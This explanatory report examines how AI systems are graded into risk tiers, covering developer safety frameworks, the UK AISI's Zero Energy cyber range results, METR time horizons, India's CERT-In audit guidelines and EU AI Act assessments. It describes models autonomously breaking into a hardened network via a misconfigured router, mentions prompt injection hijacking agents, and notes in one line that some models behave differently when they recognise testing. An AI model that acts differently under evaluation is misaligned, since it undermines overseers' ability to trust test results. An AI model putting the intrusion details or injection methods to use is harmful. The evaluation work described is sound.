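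Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how uncertain a grade can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, but measured against 2018–2024. Because the estimate is close to the threshold with a wide margin on both sides, uses a different baseline, and includes some acceleration that AI may not have caused, two careful assessors could easily assign different grades.

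Outsiders can't resolve this question by examining the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's summary. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was a reasonable concern that the material could help other developers advance faster.

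### Who assigns the tier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own framework. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives developers who sign it a common structure. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

| Framework | Domains | Tiers | Who decides |
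|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Include chemical and biological weapons and AI research | Separate thresholds for each danger | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | "Critical capability levels" | Google's internal governance bodies |
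| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer identifies | Defined by each developer | The developer, subject to the Commission's supervision |

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version matched each level of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the safety levels in an appendix, and its main parts are a roadmap of safety goals and a series of Risk Reports. Anthropic now treats a threshold as one input into an argument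 about overall risk.

Anthropic writes those reports, but since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. Outsiders can therefore challenge a grade but not assign one.

OpenAI uses "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier and "Critical" for those that could open up entirely new ones. These definitions mostly describe what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend more on consequences. In the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the critical level for cyber risk if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. That depends partly on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out such attacks and how well their targets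 are protected. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to allow time to prepare a response.

Grades from different companies aren't interchangeable because their definitions differ. A model that OpenAI would call High might be above or below Google DeepMind's cyber level, even if both companies had the same test results.

The Code of Practice doesn't remove these differences. Signatories must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each of the Code's four specified risks, including at least one tier that the developer's model hasn't reached. Despite their name, these are mainly capability tiers, because the Code requires developers to define them by what a model can do, although they may add estimates of risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have all signed the Code, don't have to use the same ones.

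Letting developers do the grading is practical because they have the fullest access to the model, they can test it long before release, and some of the test results would be useful to criminals. But a lower grade usually means fewer safeguards and an earlier launch. The Commission's AI Office can question a developer's tiers and evaluate the model, which is the strongest outside check in any of the four frameworks. In OpenAI's case, another government body has recently tested whether a high grade was justified.

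### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described how three OpenAI models had performed on the institute's hardest cyber range. OpenAI had graded GPT-5.6 Sol as High and considered the two newer models Critical. AISI says it has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. The aim was to see whether a model could discover and exploit a way in without help, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2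 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. Each model began on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login for the company's domains. AISI told it only to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

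AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards to measure ability. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a true success rate as low as 78%. The result for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish, so its value as evidence depends on why those runs stopped. But the gap between the two newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to luck, assuming AISI gave Sol more than a handful of attempts.

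How the models succeeded is also relevant to the grade. They formed and tested hypotheses about the services they were attacking, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a comparable company. The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A noisy attack that lasts 15 hours gives a defender plenty to notice. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

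A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services directly and skip what AISI had intended as the first stage of the attack, breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

Other test conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

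### Whether the result supports a "Critical" grade

AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both newer models meet the Critical threshold. The evidence is strongest for the second of OpenAI's two conditions, which concerns new attack strategies against hardened targets. The models received only a goal, the network had serious protections, and nobody had planted a route for them to find. The evidence is weakest on the phrase "from start to finish", because the faulty router let the models skip the beginning. They might have got through the outer machines anyway, but this test can't show it.

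The evidence on the first condition, finding and exploiting unknown holes in many real systems, is more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI, ran GPT-6 Astra on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
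| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is a big improvement, but a model that solves none of Irregular's hardest challenges doesn't obviously meet OpenAI's condition, which covers all levels of severity. However, Irregular's levels of difficulty aren't the same as OpenAI's levels of severity, since a security hole that is easy to exploit can do enormous damage.

The Critical grade is reasonable despite these doubts, because OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two conditions. If OpenAI waited for a flawless test, both models would stay at High in the meantime, although they had already taken over a protected network 23 times between them. But the grade is based on what the models can do without their safeguards. A customer can't use it to judge how likely the released product is to take part in an attack, and AISI warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards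 on.

### Uneven ability

A single grade for a whole model would have to combine abilities that vary widely. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected network without help, but that is little evidence of whether it can judge a legal argument or give sound advice to someone in distress. Under a worst-factor rule, its Critical rating in cybersecurity would set the overall grade. An auditor of a film recommendation chatbot built on the model could learn from that grade that the model is dangerous in some way, but not whether the chatbot works.

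This unevenness arises because developers train models by reinforcement learning mostly on tasks where software can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in those fields, but cautions that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks without easily checked answers. METR's tests also suggest that models are weaker at such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

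The developers' frameworks partly solve this by grading each domain separately, but ability is uneven within domains too. In Irregular's results, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be chance, but the results also suggest that the challenges that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for models. A tester therefore can't safely assume that a model that fails at one level will fail at everything above it.

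### The effect of tools and budgets

A capability grade applies only to a model with the tools, instructions and computing budget it had during the test. AISI has estimated how quickly models improve at cyber tasks by testing them with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. Under the 2.5 million limit, AISI would probably have stopped every run before the model got in and recorded the same result as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

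Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones were also still rising when it reached its token limit. Testers should report a score obtained at such a limit as a minimum. The budget also matters for deciding which attackers to worry about. Many criminals could afford the $168 that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost, but an attack that required $10 million in computing would be limited mostly to governments and large organisations.

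The developer can't foresee every tool its customers will add. A company that connects its coding agent to a good vulnerability scanner may end up with a system that is better at cyberattacks than the one the developer graded, even though the model is the same.

### Worn-out tests

Tests become less useful as models improve, because a test can't distinguish a model that gets nearly everything right from a better one. Models may also have seen the problems, or discussions of them, in their training data.

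noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from OpenAI's own figures. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve attacking known vulnerabilities. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. The newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder, but a difference of 61 points suggests that the first score said little about how the model would do on unfamiliar software.

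Another sign that a test has become less useful is that it ranks models in the wrong order. Irregular has a suite of short, well-defined exercises alongside its longer challenges. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard exercises at least once. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that Irregular considers stronger on every suite, solved 20 of 22. If the exercises were the same, the number solved at least once no longer helps to compare the two models.

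Harder tests don't necessarily stay useful for long either. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI then built Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Zero Energy can still show whether a new model has reached the level of GPT-6 Astra, but it can measure how far a model exceeds that level only through the time and cost of solving it.

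### Test scores and real-world help

DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The paper followed weekly sessions in which British officials used advanced models to scan the government's public code. Someone still has to work out which reported problems are genuine and repair them without breaking anything else.

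In biology, the gap between a model's test scores and the practical help it gives can be wider, because much of the work is physical. A model may answer questions about growing cells better than most biologists, but a novice who follows its advice can still contaminate the cells.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

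This trial is better evidence about misuse by novices than any quiz, but it doesn't rule out that the models helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

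The trial also used models from mid-2025. Such trials take months, and developers had already released better models by the time the results came out. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a model's knowledge. A developer could therefore reasonably cite the trial as evidence that test scores overstated how much one generation of models helped novices, but not as a reason to give the next generation a lower grade.

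Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes any of these results less certain.

### How quickly a grade ages

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how fast general-purpose models are improving. METR first estimates how long human experts need for each task in a large collection. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve for each model, which relates the length of a task to the chance that the model completes it. The curve can be written as

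*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

*P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *k* determines how steeply the curve falls. *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and a *k* of 0.86 completes 80% of four-hour tasks and about 12% of 200-hour tasks.

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. A model may finish or fail a task of that difficulty in minutes.

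In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about ten in a year, compared with 3.3 at the earlier rate. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

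The measure mostly covers software tasks whose results a program can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who post the graph as if it showed that models will soon replace a large share of office workers. The poor results on judgement and philosophy give good reason to take that criticism seriously. A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean a model is ten times as dangerous, or that its ability to help with biological weapons has grown at the same rate.

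The estimates are also imprecise, particularly for long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central figure, down from 4.4 times with the older set of tasks. The trend also changes somewhat with the choice of tasks. But even if the true doubling time were six months, horizons would quadruple in a year.

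Cyber ability has followed a similar course. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend as well. Over a year, the November estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times, and the February estimate implies almost six times.

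These trends compare successive models, and a particular model doesn't become more capable just by getting older. Its grade can still go out of date if people find better ways to use it or its developer trains it further. A product changes faster when a company replaces its model and leaves everything else as it was. An auditor who examined the customer chatbot in January and returned the following January might find the same name, screen and instructions, but a far more capable model.

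If a regulator wanted horizons to no more than double between tests, it would need new tests about every 3.6 months, which leaves little time to do them well. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because rushing evaluations had led to poorer elicitation. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. At METR's current rate, horizons roughly triple in that time.

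## Classifying a system under India's audit guidelines

India has no general AI law and therefore no legal list of high-risk uses like the EU's. Its four-tier scheme comes from CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which issued guidelines on AI security audits on 4 November 2026. Business Standard reports that the guidelines call for classifying every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, whatever its sector. Presumably each organisation classifies its own systems, since CERT-In probably couldn't classify every AI system in India.

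### The factors behind the tiers

According to Business Standard, the tier depends on several factors, including:

- how severe an AI-related security incident would be
- how autonomously the model or agent makes decisions
- how sensitive the affected data is, how much of it there is and how exposed it is
- whether the organisation can reverse the damage or recover the data.

Suppose a clinic in Pune with 8,000 patients uses an AI system to summarise its patients' medical records. An attacker who altered a record could hide a patient's allergy, so an incident could be severe. The system has little autonomy, because a doctor reads each summary next to the original record. Its data is very sensitive but covers only one clinic's patients, and nobody outside the clinic's network can reach the system. If an attacker changed or deleted records, the clinic could restore them from a backup, but it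 could not get stolen records back.

Most of these factors resemble the general criteria for sorting AI systems, but CERT-In ties them to a security incident. That suits an agency that handles cyberattacks, but it fits less well when a system does harm while working as its owner intended. For example, a bank's loan model might turn down reliable borrowers from poor districts without anyone attacking it. Whether that harm raises the model's tier depends on how broadly CERT-In defines an AI-related security incident. The audit covers bias and fairness, but the auditor may not examine them closely if the bank has put the model in a low tier.

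The reported factors also don't include the probability of an incident. Exposure comes closest, since attackers can reach data on a public website more easily than data on a closed network. A system that could cause a disaster would therefore not drop to a low tier just because its owner considers a disaster unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues find a similar severity-first approach in the EU AI Act.

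### From the factors to a tier

Business Standard lists the factors but gives no rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the result. An assessor might rate the clinic's system as follows, from 1 (lowest risk) to 4 (highest).

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | A changed record could harm a patient |
| Autonomy | 1 | A doctor checks every summary |
| Sensitivity of the data | 4 | Medical records |
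| Scale of the data | 2 | 8,000 patients |
| Exposure of the data | 1 | Closed network |
| Reversibility | 3 | The clinic can restore lost records but not recall stolen ones |

The six ratings average 2.33, which rounds to 2 and makes the system moderate risk. If the assessor instead treats the data as a single factor and gives it the highest of its three ratings, the four remaining numbers (3, 1, 4 and 3) average 2.75, which rounds to 3 and makes the system high risk. Under the worst-factor rule, the rating of 4 for sensitivity makes it critical. Two assessors who agree on every rating could therefore place the system two tiers apart if they use different methods.

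Averaging fails here for the same reason as with the chlorine controller. A doctor who checks the summaries doesn't stop a thief from copying the records. But if the worst-factor rule included autonomy, an agent that sorts a company's holiday photographs without supervision would be in the top tier.

A reasonable compromise is to start with the worst harm an incident could do, whether to people or through their data, and then raise or lower the tier based on the other factors. Autonomy should count for more where the system can act on something valuable, and reversibility should lower the tier only if the organisation has tested its backups. Whatever rule a company chooses, it should write it down before rating its first system, so that it can't choose the rule afterwards to get the tier it wants.

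### Autonomy and capability

CERT-In's reported factors account for a model's capability mainly through autonomy, but capability and autonomy are different. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-protected network, but a system that uses it only to draft letters for an employee to approve has little autonomy. A much weaker model that pays invoices without anyone's approval has far more autonomy.

Giving the invoice system the higher rating makes sense if the main worry is an honest mistake, because nobody would stop a wrong payment, but less sense if the worry is an attacker. An attacker can hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection). If the hijacked system has the necessary tools, a very capable model may be able to find security holes that a weaker one would miss. An assessor could account for this under severity, but would have to know what the model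 can do.

The reported factors don't include test scores or training compute, so a company can classify a system without testing its model. This is convenient for the many firms that buy their models from someone else. But if the company later switches to a far more capable model and keeps the same permissions and data, the ratings might not change.

Auditing AI tools by capability category would be a separate scheme, in which a regulator first groups the tools by what they can do, such as whether they can write working cyberattacks, and then sets an audit for each group. The Indian government has shown interest in the most capable models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, spoke about the planned AI rules in July 2026. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports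 that policymakers want to address the risks of frontier models while leaving startups and researchers enough flexibility. The report doesn't mention capability categories or audits, so this falls well short of a proposal for such a scheme.

### What the tier decides

A system's tier is connected to the depth, frequency and independence of its audit, the amount of documentation, the level of human oversight, and the requirements for monitoring and reporting. The tier very likely determines the audit, but Business Standard appears to describe the reverse, saying that companies get their tier because of how deep, frequent and independent their audits are. If that were literally true, an organisation would have to audit a system before it could find out how closely to audit it, and a system nobody had examined might end up in a low tier for that reason.

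Human oversight could plausibly both affect a system's tier and be required by it. The clinic's doctor checks the summaries, which is a reason to rate the system's autonomy low, but a high tier might also require those checks. If the clinic counts the checks when choosing the tier, it should make sure that the resulting tier still requires them. Otherwise, it could use the checks to justify a low tier and then stop them because a low-tier system doesn't need them.

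It is also unclear whether a tier applies to a single system or a whole company, because Business Standard mentions both. If tiers apply to systems, a hospital group with one critical system and 39 trivial ones can concentrate on the critical one. If they apply to companies, all 40 systems might need the closest audit, which would defeat the purpose of sorting them.

### Requirements in every tier

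Enterprises should audit systems in every tier across nine domains, including governance and accountability, the data lifecycle, data quality and privacy, model risk management, bias and fairness, and explainability. The tier therefore seems to affect how deeply the auditor examines each domain rather than which domains the audit includes.

This protects against some classification mistakes, because even a system in too low a tier gets a brief look in every domain. But it takes a lot of time if each system needs its own audit. A company with 40 low-risk tools that spent half a day per domain on each tool would need 180 working days, most of a year for one auditor, before it started on its higher-risk systems. It could reduce that time by examining shared matters, such as governance, once for all its tools.

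Government bodies and private companies must report every AI-related security incident to CERT-In within six hours. They must also keep audit logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all their AI components. Synchronisation matters because an AI agent may call a model on one machine, a search tool on a second and a database on a third. If the clocks differ by several minutes, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent read a malicious document before or after it deleted data.

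CERT-In had already set these numbers in April 2022, when it issued directions requiring organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them, keep logs for 180 days and synchronise their clocks. The directions explicitly cover attacks on AI systems.

Keeping logs for 180 days is a bare minimum for an audit. An auditor who visits once a year could find that the logs for the first half of the year are gone. A company that discovers an attack after seven months may no longer have a record of how it began. For systems in the upper tiers, it would be sensible to keep logs at least as long as the interval between audits.

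Business Standard also reports that companies must make their prompts, training data, configurations and any changes to a system traceable and open to independent checks at every stage of the system's life. A company can do this for its own prompts and configurations, but usually not for the training data of a model it bought, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. The clinic could at most ask its supplier for documents and record what it received. If CERT-In applied the requirement strictly, many organisations would have to stop using commercial models, so it seems likely to make some allowance for them.

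### Small firms

Small firms and startups get no relief in the high and critical tiers, according to Hindustan Times. The best reason is that a patient whose records leak suffers just as much if the clinic is small. A small supplier can also have large customers. If a startup with ten employees runs a system for 300 hospitals, an attacker who breaks into that system may reach all the hospitals' data.

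But an audit has fixed costs. If an independent audit cost one million rupees, it would be negligible for a large bank but might equal a year's salary for one of the startup's engineers. Some small firms would buy systems from larger companies instead. That could be safer, but it would leave fewer suppliers.

The rule also makes the border between moderate and high especially important to a small firm. If CERT-In allows any relief, it can only be for systems rated below high. A firm that classifies its own system would then have a strong reason to rate it moderate, and averaging the factors instead of using the worst one could be enough to get that rating.

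### Legal force

The guidelines may not be binding, although the requirements in Business Standard's report sound mandatory. Hindustan Times reports that the document does not specify the legal provision under which CERT-In issued it, when it takes effect or the consequences of ignoring it.

CERT-In's earlier documents were clearer about their legal basis. The section on authority in its general audit policy of July 2025 refers to section 70B of the Information Technology Act of 2000, which established CERT-In's role. The 2022 directions also rest on section 70B, under which failing to comply can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison. A company that hides an attack on its AI system could therefore be breaking the law even if the new guidelines are only advice. The legal position of a company that never assigns its systems to the four tiers is much less certain, because the 2022 directions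 contain no such tiers.

Guidelines without penalties can still have an effect. A bank could require its suppliers to follow them, a government department could include them in its tenders, and an insurer could ask about them before selling a policy. These measures affect companies that want contracts or insurance, but not a company that builds a risky system for its own use and would rather not have it audited.

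### The 2025 audit policy

The AI guidelines build on ideas that CERT-In already applied to ordinary computer systems. According to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*, how often an organisation needs an audit under the 2025 policy depends on how critical its computer systems are. The organisation should also have an audit after every major change to its infrastructure or applications. If replacing the model inside a product counts as a major change, this rule would partly make up for the lack of a capability factor in the AI guidelines, because an auditor would examine the product again even if the new model did not move it to another tier.

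Applications built without secure design and development practices should not be considered for an audit under that policy. This saves auditors from listing hundreds of faults that developers should have fixed first. But it could delay outside examination of the least secure systems unless someone checks that the developers fix those faults.

The 2025 policy also treats some sensitive systems separately. Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean* describes a checklist of 282 controls for audits of critical government applications that involve sensitive personal data. The article also advises businesses to stop relying only on scanning tools and adopt layered audits with documented evidence. That advice is even more relevant to AI systems, because a scanner can find an outdated software library but not a biased loan model.

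### Why CERT-In acted

CERT-In argues that governing AI requires technical testing, continuous monitoring, human oversight and outside assurance, in addition to ethical principles and conventional cybersecurity controls. It had already made part of this argument in May, in a plan for defending against AI-assisted attacks. CERT-In (2026) warned that attackers were exploiting weaknesses faster and that organisations could no longer rely solely on periodic assessments. An annual audit will usually come too late if an attacker needs only days to exploit a new security hole.

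In October, CERT-In published an advisory on attacks by AI models and agents, and said that most of the targeted companies did not know their networks had been breached. Experts quoted in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) took the advisory as a call for stricter security. About a week later, Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026) reported that the government was planning a review after a cluster of breaches.

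CERT-In's finding about unnoticed attacks is a good argument for logs and monitoring. It also shows a weakness in the six-hour rule, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Better detection would help those companies more than a shorter deadline.

Industry and civil society groups objected to the same reporting and logging rules when CERT-In introduced them in 2022. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, asked for 72 hours to report instead of six, so that companies could first find out what had happened. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, criticised the data retention rules as a threat to privacy. Both objections have some force for AI, because it can take days to establish whether an attacker manipulated an agent or the agent simply made a mistake, and prompt logs can contain users' medical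 or financial details. The six-hour deadline is easier to defend if a company can send a short first report and correct it later.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

CERT-In's four tiers also fit the government's general policy of focusing on how AI is used. The IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025, a year before CERT-In's document. CIO&Leader's *AI Governance*, an article for technology managers, explains that the guidelines put more weight on how people use AI than on how developers build it, and favour oversight graded by impact. Under the guidelines, people should also keep meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible, which is close to CERT-In's concern with autonomy.

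The ministry chose broad principles over a new law because, according to Business Today's *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety*, existing laws on information technology, data protection, intellectual property and competition can deal with many of the risks. One of the principles is "Innovation over Restraint". According to the foreword, a few global players control most of the computing power, data and models, and the government wants to spread these more widely. A government trying to build up its own AI industry has reason to avoid costly rules for every product, and sorting by impact lets it limit the strictest rules to a minority of systems.

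The argument that existing laws are enough is reasonable for harms those laws already cover, such as misuse of personal data, but weaker for audits. A regulator can penalise a clinic under a data protection law after a leak, but the law doesn't set out which of the clinic's AI systems an auditor should examine first. CERT-In's guidelines fill part of that gap, but they cover only security and apparently carry no penalty.

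### The telecom regulator's draft

A company may soon have to deal with more than one set of guidelines. On 30 October 2026, five days before CERT-In's document, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published its own draft on how telecom networks should use AI responsibly (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*).

TRAI has favoured sorting AI by use since at least 2023, when it recommended regulating AI according to risk, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. That proposal went further than the Governance Guidelines, which the ministry published in 2025.

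CERT-In's tiers apply in every sector, so a telephone company could need to follow both CERT-In's guidelines and TRAI's. If an AI system reroutes calls when part of the network fails, TRAI might worry mainly that customers could lose service, and CERT-In that an attacker could take over the system. Separate guidelines can be useful if TRAI knows more about networks. But if TRAI's final version has its own risk levels, the company could have to explain why the same system is moderate risk under one set of guidelines and high risk under the other.

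### The delayed consultation paper

The government has meanwhile moved towards a law. In July, Krishnan told NDTV Profit that India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation. He said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulating AI, had begun to regulate access to certain frontier models. He said India did not intend to copy the EU AI Act or the lighter approach the United States first took. He also warned that the law would take time because it had to keep pace with the technology.

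On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper is meant to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Such a framework generally combines legal duties with technical measures, such as tools that label or detect AI-generated images. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) lists AI safety and deepfakes as the paper's main subjects. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw calling deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". He also wanted the industry to take responsibility for dealing with AI's problems, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026).

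Two weeks later, Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that only months earlier, the government had thought a law covering all sectors was not yet needed.

Deepfakes are one reason the planned law may need different categories from CERT-In's. Someone can make a deepfake with an image generator that is working normally, has little autonomy and holds no sensitive records. If assessors consider only security incidents, they could put the generator in the lowest tier, even though a deepfake made with it might ruin someone's reputation.

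The promised month ended in early November, a few days after CERT-In issued its guidelines. The paper was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry gave developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay is understandable, because a paper that left out the latest models would soon look out of date. But models will keep improving, so the same reason could justify another delay every few months.

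A company that wants to follow CERT-In's guidelines can prepare for later changes by recording the facts it used to assign each system's tier. A later law might define "high risk" differently, but the company would still need to know what data a system holds, which tools it can use and who checks its work. It would also help to record which model each system runs on, in case the law gives capability more weight than CERT-In does.

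## Matching the audit to the category

A system's category can change who audits it, what the auditor may see, how deeply they look and how often they return. An audit can be strong on one of these and weak on another. An outside auditor who may read only the provider's documents can find less than an employee with full access to the system, although the employee has more reason to keep quiet. A short check every month will catch a change of model that a thorough audit every four years would miss.

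CERT-In's guidelines link a system's tier to the depth, frequency and independence of its audit. The EU AI Act sets the same requirements for every high-risk system, covering risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. High-risk systems differ mainly in who has to check that they meet these requirements, and the choice of assessor largely determines the rest of the audit.

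### Checks by the provider

The lightest procedure is "internal control", described in Annex VI of the Act. The provider confirms that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product) complies with the Act. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documents. It then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the AI system complies (INNOQ, *Annex VI*). The provider must keep the file for ten years, but no outsider reads it unless an authority asks to see it.

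Article 43 requires internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The provider of the CV tool already classifies its own product, and under internal control it also decides whether the product meets the requirements.

Biometrics is the exception, and it includes the call centre software that reads customers' emotions from their voices. The software's provider may use internal control only if it fully applies harmonised standards (the official EU technical standards) or "common specifications", which the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. The provider of the chlorine controller can check its own work either way, even though a wrong dose could kill someone, so the severity of the possible harm doesn't explain the difference.

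According to Recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, and the risks in Annex III are of a different kind. This concern is reasonable, since someone who knows how to test the brakes of a lift can't necessarily tell whether a hiring tool treats women fairly. A compulsory assessment by people who lack the skills would add cost and false confidence. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas by delegated act, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

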